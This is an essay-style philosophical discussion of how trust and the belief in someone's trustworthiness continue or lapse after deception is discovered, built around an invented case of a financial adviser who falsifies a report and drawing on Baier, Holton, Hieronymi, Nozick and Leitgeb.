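# Continuing and lapsing beliefs in trustworthiness: how discovered deception ends trust

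## Trust, reliance and deception

Trust is an attitude that people take towards those they depend on for something that matters to them. Patients trust surgeons, for example, and savers trust the people who manage their money. Someone who trusts another person usually also believes that person is trustworthy. This belief may last a lifetime, but it can end quickly if they discover that the person has deceived them. Whether the trust ends too depends partly on whether trust requires the belief, which philosophers dispute. Experimenters have studied how people behave after being deceived.

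Philosophers were late to study trust. When Annette Baier wrote *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), she found no general account of the morality of trust in the tradition she knew, although Locke had discussed trust in governments and Christian moralists had discussed trust in God. Later writers still use or dispute her distinctions, and one invented case can introduce most of them.

A financial adviser manages the savings of a client who knows little about investment, and sends her a short report each month on what they earned. All twelve reports that year look good, and by spring she has stopped reading past the first paragraph. In October she asks him in passing whether the summer went as well as it seemed to, and he says it did. In January she learns from a letter from the bank that holds the investments that they fell in July, though the July report showed a gain. She has not yet checked the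 other eleven reports, but when she asks the bank for its July records, nothing in the July report matches them, because the adviser invented it.

### Trust and reliance

To rely on someone or something is to act on the expectation that they will perform. The client relies on the post to bring the reports and on her calculator to add up her tax, though she need not be certain of either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* sets out Richard Holton's view that relying on an event only requires planning on the supposition that it will happen, and that people can plan on things they half doubt.

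Most philosophers treat trust as reliance with something added, and they disagree about the addition. Baier thinks it is dependence on the other person's good will. She imagines a shop where someone has deliberately poisoned food on the shelves. Customers may still rely on the shop because they have nowhere else to go, and they may count on new security guards to deter other poisoners, but they no longer trust the people around them. Reliance can rest on another person's habits, fear or greed, as when a blackmailer relies on his victim. In Baier's best-known example, Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, he would have disappointed them, but he would not have let them down or betrayed them.

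The client's own reactions reflect the same distinction. A broken calculator annoys her, but the July report leaves her feeling betrayed, with good reason. She may still keep her savings where they are until March to avoid a penalty for moving them sooner, and pay an accountant to check every figure in the meantime. She would then be relying on the adviser's fear of losing his licence. Baier describes a similar decline in a marriage. A husband who concludes that only fear of sanctions keeps his wife to her duties no longer trusts her and merely relies on a threat. If he is sensible, he will leave her almost nothing to decide for herself.

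Critics cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on trust object to making good will part of trust. They argue that people trust strangers without presuming good will in them, and that a confidence trickster relies on his victim's good will without trusting the victim. Katherine Hawley bases trust on commitment instead. In her example, recounted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, a colleague regularly brings too much lunch to work and someone else eats the leftovers. The eater relies on the colleague but has no cause to feel betrayed on a day without leftovers. If the two had arranged to eat together and the colleague had talked about what he would bring, he would owe an apology for not bringing lunch. Hawley's account suits a paid adviser better than Baier's does. The client may never have supposed that the adviser felt anything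 for her, but she counted on him to report truthfully because he had undertaken to do so.

### Truster, trustee and task

Baier analyses trust as a three-place relation in which one person trusts another with something valued. Other philosophers put an action in the third place, so that one person trusts another to do something. The person who trusts is the truster, and the person they trust is the trustee. Here the truster is the client and the trustee is the adviser, whose two tasks are to invest the savings sensibly and to report truthfully on how they are doing.

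The distinction between the adviser's tasks matters in January. The invented report is direct evidence about his reporting, but he may still choose investments well. In principle, the client could stop trusting his reports and still trust his choice of investments. Baier's analysis gives a reason to doubt that she could do so for long. A trustee needs discretion because the truster cannot supervise everything, and would hardly be trusting if she did. Trusting someone with discretion includes trusting them not to mislead the truster about how they have used it. The adviser's reports were the client's only view of his investing, so once she doubts them, she has little basis for judging the rest of his work.

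Some philosophers deny that trust always involves a particular task. People also say simply that they trust someone. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul Faulkner argues that this form must be the basic one, since an infant trusts its mother without any task in mind. Baier conceded near the end of her paper that there are people one would not trust with anything, and that her three-place analysis had failed to capture why. The client may likewise stop distinguishing between the adviser's tasks and just not trust him.

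Trustworthiness is a property of the trustee. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives competence and willingness as its clear conditions. An adviser must also be honest, because part of the job is telling clients things they cannot check. A trustee is therefore trustworthy in a matter if they are competent, willing and honest in it. Philosophers disagree about whether motive also matters. Russell Hardin thinks it is enough that the trustee wants to maintain the relationship and so treats the truster's interests as part of his own. On this view, an adviser who reported truthfully only to keep his fee might count as trustworthy. Baier would probably have disagreed, since her lectures *Trust* (1991) exclude people who are too calculating about what they gain or lose by being honest.

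Trust is an attitude and trustworthiness is a property, so they can change at different times. The adviser stopped being trustworthy in July at the latest, but the client kept trusting him until January. During those months her trust was misplaced, although it was justified because she had good evidence for it.

### Two beliefs and their strength

The client can believe that the adviser is trustworthy without believing that his next report will be accurate, and vice versa. The two beliefs are easy to confuse, and on the simplest account of trust as belief, trusting someone to do something involves believing that they will do it. Suppose that after January a regulator starts checking each report before it goes out. The client may then be surer than ever that the February report will be accurate, and equally sure that the adviser is dishonest. Or suppose the adviser had been honest all along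 and had fallen seriously ill in September. The client would have believed him trustworthy and expected no report.

Baier gives the example of a man who has a standing order with his bank to send the same flowers on the same birthday every year. The recipient can count on the flowers, but if she said she trusted him to remember, she would be speaking ironically at best. Baier thinks trust includes a belief, usually an implicit one, about the other person's good will and competence. She denies that trust is merely confidence that the person will do a range of particular things.

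Katherine Dormandy (2020), in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a collection on trust and knowledge, distinguishes expecting that someone will do something from expecting it of them, or demanding it. A woman who has worked late may expect that her partner will wash the dishes, because he usually does on such evenings, without expecting it of him, since it is her turn. In January the client stops expecting that the adviser will report truthfully, but she is angry because she still expects it of him.

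Beliefs also vary in strength. To believe something outright is to treat it as settled, as the client did until January, making no plans for the possibility that her adviser was lying. A degree of belief is a level of confidence, which can be written as a number between 0 and 1. The two are connected, but there is no agreed number at which confidence becomes belief. According to Dormandy, philosophers who think trust includes an expectation that the trustee will come through disagree about how strong it has to be. Some require belief, while others accept any positive expectation, down to a probability just above ½.

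The client may meet the weaker of those requirements but not the stronger. For example, her confidence that the next report will be truthful might fall from 0.98 in December to 0.6 in January. She would still think a truthful report more likely than an invented one, so she would meet the weaker requirement. But hardly anyone would say that she believes the report will be truthful, and she would be foolish to act as if she did. After a smaller fall, perhaps to 0.95, she might still believe it outright. Her belief in the adviser's trustworthiness can likewise lose some of its strength or cease to be a belief at all.

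### What the adviser did

Dictionaries define deceiving as causing someone to believe what is false. James Edwin Mahon, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), finds this too broad, since by that standard a white object that looks red in a certain light deceives whoever sees it. Many philosophers therefore require that the deceiver intend to cause the false belief. On this view, an adviser who copied a figure wrongly by accident would have misled his client without deceiving her. Deceiving someone also requires that they come to believe the falsehood, while lying to them does not. *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions* (Heidenreich, 2016) gives the example of an estate agent who lies about the quality of a parquet floor to a customer who is not deceived because he happens to be a skilled carpenter.

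In a 1977 article that Mahon discusses at length, Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan classified deception by what happens to the victim's beliefs and by whether the deceiver causes the result or knowingly lets it happen. Their classification gives eight cases when applied to an adviser and a client.

| Effect on the client | The adviser brings it about | The adviser lets it happen |
|---|---|---|
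| She acquires a false belief | He reports a gain in a month of losses | He sees her misread a loss as a gain and says nothing |
| She continues in a false belief | He assures her that an invented figure was right | He never corrects the figure |
| She ceases to hold a true belief | He distracts her so that she forgets a loss she knew about | He watches her forget it |
| She never acquires a true belief | He removes the page that lists the losses | He leaves her unaware that the page exists |

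On Chisholm and Feehan's account, continuing in a false belief counts as the result of deception when the victim would have given the belief up but for what the deceiver did. Unlike most, they also allowed that deception could be unintentional. Mahon disagrees, and he also doubts that the last two rows of the table describe deception, because the victim ends up ignorant (having no idea what the capital of Estonia is) rather than mistaken (thinking that it is Riga). His own definition keeps the first two effects. He holds that to deceive is intentionally to cause another person to have or to continue in a false belief, which the deceiver knows or truly believes to be false, by bringing about evidence on which the person bases it. The clause about evidence excludes unusual cases, such as implanting a belief by brain surgery. The adviser's case requires only the core of the definition, intentionally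 causing someone to acquire a false belief or to continue in one.

The adviser's July report caused his client to acquire the false belief that her savings had grown that month. She probably forgot the figure within a week. She left her savings with him because of an older belief, created by his six earlier reports, that he was an honest adviser. Inventing the seventh report made that belief false, and from then on he only had to keep it from ending. When she asked about the summer in October, a truthful answer would have ended it immediately. He said that the summer had gone well, and the belief continued. That reply passes Chisholm and Feehan's test, and it also counts as deception on Mahon's stricter definition. His silence in the other months counts as deception on Chisholm and Feehan's classification, but is doubtful on Mahon's.

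Concealing an abuse of trust is easier than persuasion because the victim has no new claim to accept or examine. Baier thought such concealment was the special danger of trust. People who trust are vulnerable to harm they have not yet noticed, and a trustee who passes off an abuse as an honest use of discretion keeps their trust and can harm them again.

The July report and the October reply were also lies, which makes them worse than silence on Chisholm and Feehan's view. They argue, in a passage reproduced in the teaching handout *Why Lying is Worse Than Trickery*, that asserting something gives the hearer a right to expect that the speaker believes it. Other kinds of deception, on their view, give the hearer no such right, so only lying is "essentially a breach of faith".

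### Three questions about the ending

Baier thought that trust is there from infancy, before anyone chooses it, and that its endings need more explanation than its beginnings. The chapter *Baier's Hume* quotes her phrase for these endings, "the ceasings to trust". The client's case raises three questions.

The bank's records defeat her belief that the adviser is trustworthy, meaning that they take away her justification for it. Whether her trust must then end depends on what trust is. If trusting him consists partly in believing him trustworthy, she cannot give up the belief and keep the trust, but she can if hope or a decision to rely on him can be enough for trust.

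Baier gives considerations for and against ending trust after a deception is discovered. If a truster comes to suspect that the trustee's purposes conflict with his own, she writes, he will "sensibly withdraw his trust". But she thinks trust can stay rational under suspicion if the truster is confident that the trustee's better motives will win. She also thinks that no trust relationship lasts without some willingness to forgive. An adviser who invented one report in twelve might regret it as a lapse, or might have invented others that the client has not found.

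Baier wrote that trust is "never hard to destroy", and that learning that the other party relies on concealment undermines a relationship "fairly automatically". She supported these claims about how people behave with examples but no measurements. A deceived client may leave at once, stay and check every figure, or accept an apology and within months rely on the other party as before. Only observation can establish how often people respond in each way.

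## When a belief continues and when it lapses

The client went on believing that her adviser was honest until the bank's letter arrived in January. Her belief could have ended at any time after the July report if she had asked the bank a single question. A belief that lasts a long time may still be one that could easily have ended.

A belief can continue or lapse over time or across scenarios. Over time, it continues while the person holds it and lapses when they stop. A scenario is one way things might be or turn out, including what the trustee does and what evidence reaches the truster. Across scenarios, a belief continues if the person would hold it in every scenario under consideration, and lapses if there is at least one in which they would no longer hold it. "Continuing" and "lapsing" are plain descriptions, as philosophers have no established terms for the pair.

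How long someone has held a belief doesn't determine whether it is continuing or lapsing. In December the client had held her belief for most of a year, but it was still a lapsing belief because she would have given it up in some scenarios. A client who would explain away any evidence against her adviser has a continuing belief, even if she hired him last week.

### How long trust lasts

Philosophers have paid little attention to how trust extends over time. In *Trust, Testimony, and Transmission*, Ólafsson (2025) distinguishes the moment when someone finds that they trust, which he calls a trust affirmation, from the ongoing trust that follows. The affirmation is involuntary and too brief for checking or second thoughts. Ongoing trust lasts until the trustee has done what they were trusted to do or failed to do it, but it can end sooner. For example, someone who lends a friend a car may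 reconsider and stop trusting him while he is still out driving.

Ongoing trust is definite if the action has an end point and indefinite if it has none. Trusting a flatmate to close the gate tonight is definite, because once she has closed it there is nothing left to trust her to do. Trusting her to close it every night is indefinite, because no single closing completes the task. Ólafsson compares this distinction with Zeno Vendler's classification of verbs, in which running a mile has an end point but running does not, and any part of a run is itself running.

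Many ordinary arrangements involve both forms. Ólafsson gives the example of trusting a partner to bring coffee to bed every morning, which he treats as indefinite trust about every morning together with definite trust about each one. The client likewise trusted her adviser to report truthfully on July and to keep reporting truthfully for as long as he managed her savings. A truthful report could complete her trust about that month, but no number of them could complete her trust in him as someone who reports truthfully.

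An end point is of limited use to a truster who cannot tell whether the trustee reached it. Ólafsson therefore distinguishes resolving trust from confirming it. The trustee resolves trust by doing what she was trusted to do, out of commitment to the truster, and the truster confirms it by coming to know that she has done so. He imagines an office worker who gives a colleague $50 in cash for a charity that accepts donations only in person, answers no questions about them and allows no recording. When the colleague returns without the cash, the worker does not know where it went. He can go on trusting her as much as before, but he has no grounds for trusting her more, and it would be a mistake to treat this errand as a reason to send her with a larger sum next time. He would have grounds if the charity telephoned to acknowledge each donation.

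Ólafsson classifies the version without the telephone call as indefinite trust. That does not fit his own definition, because he accepts that the colleague would resolve the trust by handing over the money, whether or not anyone heard about it. The two versions differ in whether the worker can confirm anything.

The client was in the same position as the worker without the telephone call. Each report showed that the adviser had reported, but only the bank could confirm that he had reported truthfully. Ólafsson observes that a truster who gets no confirmation has to go on trusting that the job was done, and the client did this with the July report until January. She also grew more confident without confirmation, which he thinks the worker should not do, until she was reading only the first paragraph. The reports were some evidence of the adviser's honesty, because a careless cheat might have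 sent figures that contradicted each other, but a careful cheat would have sent twelve reports just like these.

### What the adviser does and what the client learns

Trust can be limited by context as well as by duration. Kearns (2022), in *Contextual Trust*, describes lending his car to an English friend who had just passed an American driving test in a quiet suburb. The friend then drove the wrong way down a one-way street in San Francisco and nearly hit the oncoming traffic. Kearns went on trusting him to drive alone in the suburbs, but not in the city or in torrential rain. He concludes that trust is a relation between a truster, a trustee, an action and a context.

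Kearns's contexts limit what he trusts his friend to do. He knows which context his friend is in, but the client may not know which scenario she is in. Her scenarios differ in what the adviser is like and in what she finds out about him, which gives four combinations.

| | No evidence of dishonesty reaches her | Evidence of dishonesty reaches her |
|---|---|---|
| **The adviser is honest** | She continues to believe that he is honest, and she is right | She stops believing that he is honest, though he is (the bank has sent her another customer's records) |
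| **The adviser is dishonest** | She continues to believe that he is honest, and she is wrong | She stops believing that he is honest, and she is right to |

Ideally, the client would believe in the adviser's honesty whenever he was honest and stop whenever he was not, but she can respond only to evidence. She therefore goes wrong in two of the four combinations of honesty and evidence, when misleading evidence turns her against an honest adviser and when she gets no evidence against a dishonest one.

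A client may stop trusting an honest adviser because her bank accidentally mixed up its customers' records, but the adviser can ask for a correction. A dishonest adviser works to keep the evidence from her, so her false belief that he is trustworthy continues as long as the deception is undiscovered. He looks the same to her as an honest adviser would, since his reports arrive on time and she can see nothing wrong with them.

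The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes justified trust, which minimises the danger of trusting, from well-grounded trust, which eliminates it. The client's trust was justified, but she could not have learned from rereading the reports that it was not well grounded.

A belief that continued across all four combinations would be no improvement, because she would then believe in the adviser whatever the bank sent her. A belief in someone's honesty should lapse in some scenarios, but it is hard to say which.

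### Nozick's conditions

Robert Nozick proposed an answer in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), as part of an account of knowledge. He held that a person knows something only if it is true, they believe it, and their belief meets two further conditions. The first, now usually called sensitivity, is that they would not believe it if it were false. The second, which Nozick's readers call adherence, is that they would still believe it if it were true and circumstances were slightly different.

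Adherence excludes true beliefs that a person would give up too easily. If a client would stop believing that her honest adviser was honest on hearing any rumour about him, she does not know that he is honest, even if she never hears one. Sensitivity excludes beliefs that a person would keep even if they were false. The deceived client did not know in the autumn that her adviser was honest, because he wasn't, so a true belief is a better test of this condition. Suppose that her neighbour has an honest adviser, whose twelve truthful reports look much like the ones the client received. The neighbour's belief that her adviser is honest is true and well supported. Would she still hold it if he were dishonest?

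Nozick requires the neighbour to give up her belief only in the closest scenarios where it is false, which differ from the actual one only as much as the adviser's dishonesty requires. If he cheats clumsily in those scenarios, she would notice a mistake and stop believing in him, but if he cheats well, she would go on believing. Oddly, this means she knows her adviser is honest only if he would have cheated badly enough for her to notice.

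A standard objection to the sensitivity condition uses an example that Nozick himself discussed. A grandmother sees her grandson when he visits and can tell that he is well. If he had been ill, the family would have kept him away and told her he was well to spare her the worry, so she would still have believed it. By the sensitivity condition, she therefore does not know that he is well, even though she can see him in front of her.

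Nozick replied by holding fixed the method by which someone came to their belief. The grandmother found out that her grandson was well by looking at him. If he had been ill and she had looked at him, she would have seen that something was wrong. What the family would have told her is irrelevant, because listening to them is a different method.

The revised condition gives the right answer about the grandmother, but the neighbour still does not satisfy it. The neighbour's method is to read the reports, and a skilled cheat's reports would have convinced her too. She could satisfy the condition by comparing each report with the bank's own statements, if her adviser could not tamper with them. Describing her method as reading an honest man's reports would not help, because Nozick counts methods as the same if they seem the same to the person using them, and reading a cheat's reports would have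 seemed the same to her.

Nozick's conditions for knowledge are strict. Most people have never checked their friends' honesty in a way that would have exposed a capable liar, and it is hard to accept that none of them know their friends are honest. But the conditions do describe how a skilled deceiver stops the victim's belief from depending on whether it is true.

### Leitgeb's stability theory

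A rational belief can be false, so we can still ask what the client was entitled to believe in December, given how confident she was. In *The Stability Theory of Belief*, Leitgeb (2014) connects outright belief with degrees of belief. On his theory, a rational belief must have a high and stable probability. A proposition's probability is stable if it would stay above a threshold of at least ½ whenever the person learned something consistent with that proposition.

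Suppose the client thinks her adviser is honest with probability 0.90, a clumsy cheat with probability 0.08 and a skilled cheat with probability 0.02. (These figures ignore that a clumsy cheat would probably have slipped up within twelve reports.) If she distinguishes only these three possibilities, anything she learns that is consistent with his honesty can only rule out a kind of cheat. Ruling out the clumsy cheat would raise the probability that he is honest to 0.90/0.92, or about 0.98, and ruling out the skilled one would raise it to 0.90/0.98, or about 0.92. Her belief that he is honest is stable because nothing consistent with his honesty can lower that probability.

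Now suppose that she also distinguishes scenarios in which an invented report turns up from those in which none does. An invented report is consistent with the adviser's honesty, because a junior colleague might have made up the figures without his knowledge. She gives this a probability of 0.001 if he is honest and 0.2 if he is a cheat of either kind. The calculation is then:

- Probability that he is honest and an invented report turns up: 0.90 × 0.001 = 0.0009
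- Probability that he is a cheat and an invented report turns up: 0.10 × 0.2 = 0.02
- Probability that he is honest, given that one turns up: 0.0009 / (0.0009 + 0.02) ≈ 0.04

Discovering an invented report would lower the probability that he is honest from 0.90 to about 0.04, so the belief in his honesty, tested by itself, is no longer stable. The client is exactly as confident in him as she was before, but his honesty used to be a single possibility and is now split into a case where no invented report turns up (0.8991) and a case where one does (0.0009). New information can now eliminate the first case and leave only the second to weigh against the possibilities in which he cheats.

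Leitgeb's theory still allows the client to believe in December that her adviser is honest. It applies the stability test to the strongest proposition she believes, which is everything she believes taken together, and allows her to believe whatever follows from it. The proposition that the adviser is honest and no invented report will turn up has a probability of 0.8991. It is stable because it is again a single possibility that outweighs all the others combined. She can believe this proposition, so she can also believe that he is honest. With these numbers, however, she cannot believe that he is honest while leaving it open whether an invented report will turn up. This seems realistic, because a client who wonders whether her adviser made up the figures for July has already begun to doubt him, even if she insists that he is honest.

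### How finely to divide the possibilities

On this theory, what people may believe depends on which possibilities they distinguish, as well as on how confident they are. Leitgeb acknowledges this as a drawback but thinks it is acceptable, partly because it helps with the lottery paradox. In a fair lottery with a million tickets and one winner, each ticket is almost certain to lose. Someone who believes of each ticket that it will lose, and combines those beliefs, must conclude that no ticket will win, which they know is false.

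A lottery ticket holder can stably believe that her ticket will lose if she distinguishes only two outcomes, her ticket's winning and its losing. She cannot if she distinguishes a million outcomes, one for each ticket, because she might learn that the winner was either her ticket or number 7, and the probability that hers lost would then be ½. She can therefore never believe of every ticket that it will lose, which would contradict her knowledge that one will win. But there is something strange about a belief whose rationality depends on whether she is asking if she will win or which ticket will.

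The dependence seems more harmful when the belief is about a person, because a deceiver has strong reason to influence which possibilities occur to his victim, while nobody tries to influence how a ticket holder thinks about the lottery. An auditor routinely considers that reports may be invented. The client did not consider this in the autumn, partly because the adviser had told her in October that the summer had gone well. Her belief was stable across the three characters she had thought of, but only because she had not thought of more.

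A defender of Leitgeb could answer that his theory concerns whether a person's beliefs fit her degrees of belief, and that overlooking a possibility is a separate failing. That defence is fair, but it also means that a stable belief may not protect her against a lie.

In *Belief revision normalized*, Goodman and Salow propose that a rational person rules out a possibility if the evidence excludes it, or if it is sufficiently less normal than another possibility that the evidence leaves open. In December, the client could therefore dismiss the possibility that her adviser was dishonest as too abnormal. The bank's records then excluded the most normal scenarios, in which the July report was accurate. A junior colleague who invents figures behind an honest adviser's back is not obviously more normal than a dishonest adviser, so the client could no longer rule out dishonesty. This explains the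 lapse without requiring her to assign probabilities, but someone still has to judge how normal dishonest advisers are, and people who have been cheated before may judge it differently. Goodman and Salow also argue that the logic of rational belief revision is much weaker than philosophers usually suppose. If they are right, logic will settle less than philosophers expect about which of her beliefs should survive the news.

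### When to give a belief up

By the summer the client had forgotten most of the figures that first convinced her. In *Change in View* (1986), Gilbert Harman asks what people should do about beliefs like hers, whose grounds they no longer remember. Feldman (1989), reviewing the book, describes the two rules Harman compares. Under the rule Harman associates with foundations theories, people should keep track of their original justifications and give up any belief for which they now lack adequate justification. Under the rule he associates with coherence theories, they should give up a belief only when they positively believe that their reasons for it were no good.

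Harman prefers the coherence rule. He argues that people generally cannot remember their justifications and should not try to, because doing so would clutter their minds with information they do not need. The foundations rule would therefore require them to abandon most of what they believe. Under that rule, the client's poor memory for figures would have been enough to require her to stop believing in her adviser by June. Under the coherence rule, she could keep that belief until the bank gave her reason to doubt the reports.

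Feldman objects that Harman has left out the obvious possibility that people often acquire a new justification after losing the old one. Feldman no longer knew how he had first learned that Mario Cuomo was governor of New York, but his belief was still justified because he knew that he was generally right about prominent politicians and that nobody had corrected him lately. He thinks he would not be justified in believing that it would be sunny for next Sunday's picnic if he had no forecast in mind and no such general reason to trust the belief. The coherence rule would let him keep that belief, since he does not believe that his reasons for it were bad.

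Feldman seems right about the picnic, and his alternative also describes how the client probably reasoned in the autumn. She could not recall the figures, but she knew that months had passed without any sign of trouble. A successful deception would also have produced no sign of trouble. Nobody had corrected her about the adviser because he was the only person reporting to her.

Doyle (1992), in *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision*, argues that the foundations approach is also less demanding than Harman makes it sound. On his account, someone who loses one justification for a belief should keep the belief as long as an independent justification remains, and abandon it when the last one goes. His 1979 program, RMS, worked this way. It stored each reason as a conclusion with two lists attached, and held the conclusion as long as it held everything on the first list and nothing on the second.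 The client's reasoning would fit this format. Her conclusion is that the adviser is honest, with "the reports look good" on the first list and "he invented a report" on the second. This conclusion is an assumption. She may hold it without first proving that he invented nothing, but she must withdraw it if she learns that he did, unless she has another reason for it.

People who learn that something is wrong do not always know which belief to give up. When the bank's letter arrived, the client could no longer consistently believe both that her adviser's reports were truthful and that the bank's letters were accurate. Doyle describes the usual requirement that people revise their beliefs as little as possible, because information is hard to acquire. But there are usually several ways to remove a contradiction, and logic alone does not determine which to use. One proposal is to rank beliefs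 by how entrenched they are and give up the least entrenched. If the client's belief in her adviser was the more entrenched, she would at first have suspected the bank of a mistake. Asking for the July records was a sensible way to find out, and once they arrived, it became much harder to believe that the bank had made one.

In January the two rules agree, at least about the July report. The client no longer has a justification for believing the report, and she positively believes that it was a bad reason for trusting the adviser. People may not actually give up the belief, however, since they often keep beliefs after losing the evidence for them.

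### Trustworthiness across scenarios

The client's belief about her adviser covered how he would act in various scenarios, as well as whether he had told her the truth so far. She believed that he would tell her the truth if the investments fell, if telling it might lose him a client, and if she was not going to check.

Philip Pettit gives a general account of such claims in *The Robust Demands of the Good* (2015). He argues that goods like friendship and honesty require people to provide some benefit robustly, meaning in a range of scenarios that might have arisen as well as in the one that did. Someone who helps a friend but would stop if helping became inconvenient provides help but not friendship, even if it never becomes inconvenient. Similarly, an adviser who tells his client nothing but the truth for years is not honest with her if he does so only because the truth has always been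 welcome.

An adviser can be trustworthy without being honest in every possible scenario. Most advisers would falsify a report at gunpoint, and no sensible client would think them untrustworthy for it. Similarly, Kearns's friend could be a trustworthy driver without being able to drive blindfolded. The scenarios that matter to the client are ordinary ones in which an adviser could gain by lying, such as a bad month or dealings with a careless client.

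Harman and other philosophers known as situationists doubt that people have dispositions this steady. They point to experiments such as one by John Darley and Daniel Batson, in which seminary students who thought they were late for a talk were much less likely to stop for a man slumped in a doorway. If small changes in circumstances make so much difference, perhaps few people would tell the truth across even the ordinary scenarios. Situationists tend to think that morality could manage without assuming that many people would. Jason D'Cruz disagrees in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and the Moral Consequence of Consistency* (2015). He argues that genuine trust requires believing that people are at least capable of robust dispositions, and that anyone who gave up this belief would have to give up gratitude and resentment as well as trust.

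If D'Cruz is right, the client could not have avoided the problem by believing something more modest, for example that the adviser tends to tell the truth in good months. That belief would have been safer, and the client might still have held it after January, but it would not have been enough for trust.

Pettit's account also raises a question about when her belief became false. Suppose the investments rose every month until July and the first six reports were accurate. An adviser who would have reported a loss truthfully and one who would have invented a gain would have sent her the same six reports. If her adviser was already disposed to invent figures at the first loss, he was not trustworthy even in the spring, when everything he told her was true.

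## Whether trust can outlast the belief in trustworthiness

Given the bank's records, the client is no longer justified in believing that her adviser is trustworthy. Suppose she gives up that belief but leaves her savings with him and resolves to trust him for another year. Philosophers disagree about whether she can trust him without the belief or would only be relying on him.

According to doxastic views, trusting someone requires a belief about them. Keren, in *Trust and Belief*, describes two versions, one requiring the belief that the trustee is trustworthy and the other the belief that they will do what they are trusted to do. Non-doxastic views deny that trust requires either belief, though their defenders can accept that most people who trust someone have one of these beliefs.

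A person can lose the justification for a belief without losing the belief. A client who read the bank's records and still believed her adviser was trustworthy would have the belief that doxastic views require for trust, so she could still trust him, though not reasonably. On those views, her trust ends by definition only when she gives up the belief. She might then have no opinion about his honesty, or she might believe he is dishonest. It is easier to argue that trust survives doubt than that it survives a firm belief that he is dishonest.

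### Trust and confidence

*The Reasons of Trust* (Hieronymi, 2008) argues that we trust someone less than fully to the extent that we lack confidence in them. In its example, two people agree to meet for dinner. One of them then learns that the other's friends are all going out that evening, and starts to doubt that he will come. She goes to the restaurant anyway, and he arrives. When she tells him about her doubts, he is more bothered that she had them than impressed that she overcame them.

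Hieronymi calls this a purist's notion of trust. She accepts that people often say they have decided to trust someone they doubt, and offers her notion as a refinement of ordinary usage. Her main argument is that nobody can believe something for reasons that they think have no bearing on whether it is true. Trusting a friend may be kind or useful, and may strengthen the friendship, but none of this is evidence that the friend will do what she said. If trust requires belief, the penalty for moving her savings cannot be the client's reason for trusting her adviser, and the more she depends on reasons of that kind, the less she trusts him.

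In another of Hieronymi's examples, a woman tells a friend a secret. In one version, she is completely confident that he will keep it. In the other, she has doubts but tells him anyway, hoping to build trust between them. He repeats the secret in both versions, in the same circumstances and for the same reasons. Hieronymi thinks the confident woman suffers the greater betrayal, because her friend has broken her faith in him as well as giving away her secret. The woman who doubted him can at least tell herself that she knowingly took a risk. She may be just as upset, but partly about her own decision.

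On this view, belief alone is not enough for trust. Someone who believes a friend's statements only because she is usually right relies on her as he would on an accurate thermometer. Hieronymi tentatively suggests that a trusting belief takes the other person's competence and good will for granted and rests on that person's reasons for acting, especially the fact that the truster is relying on him or her. Keren also thinks trust takes more than belief, and adds that a truster must see reasons against taking certain precautions. The discovery in January is therefore especially damaging, because the adviser knew his client was relying on him and invented the report anyway.

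Cogley, in *Trust and the Trickster Problem*, discusses Elizabeth Edwards, whose husband John, an American politician, had been unfaithful to her. Cogley supposes that when John travels for work, as he often does, she can either keep calling him and his aides to find out whether he is with another woman or get on with her own work. If she doesn't call because she believes that the thought of her counting on him will keep him faithful, she trusts him. But she may be unsure whether he meant his promises, and decide that all she can do is leave him alone and see what happens. Or she may want to put on a brave face for their children, and merely hope that he keeps his word.

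In the last two cases, Cogley says, she entrusts the future of the marriage to her husband without trusting him. Entrusting is an action, which people can take for any reason that makes it worth doing, whereas only reasons to think the other person will come through can support trust. The difference is hard to see from outside, since an aide who noticed that the calls had stopped could not tell whether she trusted her husband again or had given up checking.

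Hieronymi allows both trust and belief to come in degrees, so trust need not end all at once. If the client's confidence in the next report falls to 0.6 but is still the right kind of confidence, she still trusts her adviser a little.

### Deciding to trust

The best-known case against the doxastic view comes from a drama class exercise. One person stands in the middle of a circle with her eyes closed while the others spin her round until she loses her bearings. She then lets herself fall, and they catch her. Richard Holton says that just before the fall she feels as if she is deciding whether to trust them, and he accepts that she is. He argues that she can decide to trust them even if she is very uncertain that they will catch her.

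Holton defines trust as reliance from what he calls the participant stance, the attitude that people take towards those they regard as responsible for their actions. People who take this stance are ready to feel gratitude or resentment. A person who lets herself fall can rely on a group to catch her, and regard them as responsible, without believing that they will catch her.

People can also have reasons for this kind of trust that are not evidence. Holton imagines a climber who can hold either a companion's hand or a rope, and who thinks they are equally reliable. The climber has an extra reason to take the hand, because trusting his companion moves their relationship a little forward.

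On Holton's account, the client can keep trusting the adviser after she stops believing he is trustworthy. She can decide to go on relying on him while still regarding him as someone who owes her the truth. Her trust would end if she moved her savings, or if she began to treat him merely as a danger to manage. Continuing to trust him might be foolish, but that would depend on how sensible her decision was as well as on her evidence about him.

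Hieronymi replies by distinguishing two people who are about to fall. The first asks herself whether she trusts the group and finds that she does. If she is still afraid, she thinks the fear irrational and tries to overcome it by reminding herself that people always catch one another in this game. The second finds that she does not know whether the group will catch her. Her fear is reasonable, so instead of arguing with it she tells herself why falling is worth the risk. Hieronymi says that only the first person fully trusts the group, while the second entrusts herself to it despite her doubts.

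The two people differ in what they think and in how they deal with their fear. Holton could accept this and still say that both trust the group, so the example does not settle which view is right.

Holton's view faces a harder problem when the trustee's task is to tell the truth. Hieronymi imagines a woman who is accused of an important but not immoral mistake and asks a friend to trust her when she says she is innocent. She wants him to believe her, not merely to act as though she were innocent. Holton thinks her friend can still decide to trust her to speak sincerely and with knowledge. As a result, the friend comes to believe what she says without having decided to believe it.

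Hieronymi objects that this belief would be unstable. The friend would know that he had acquired it through a decision unrelated to its truth, so he would see that he had no support for it and, if he were rational, would lose it. Keren adds that non-doxastic views have to explain why trusting what a speaker says always leads to believing it. A mere tendency to produce beliefs would not be enough, because fear often leads people to believe that something is dangerous, yet they can also fear things they know to be safe. Doxastic views can explain this simply, since someone who believes that a speaker is trustworthy regards her statement as good evidence.

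Both objections are stronger when the truster has already caught the speaker lying. The client can decide in January to leave her savings with the adviser despite her doubts, but she cannot decide to believe the February report. So even if Holton is right about the drama class, his view gives her a way to go on trusting the adviser with her money but little help in trusting what he tells her.

### Optimism and affective trust

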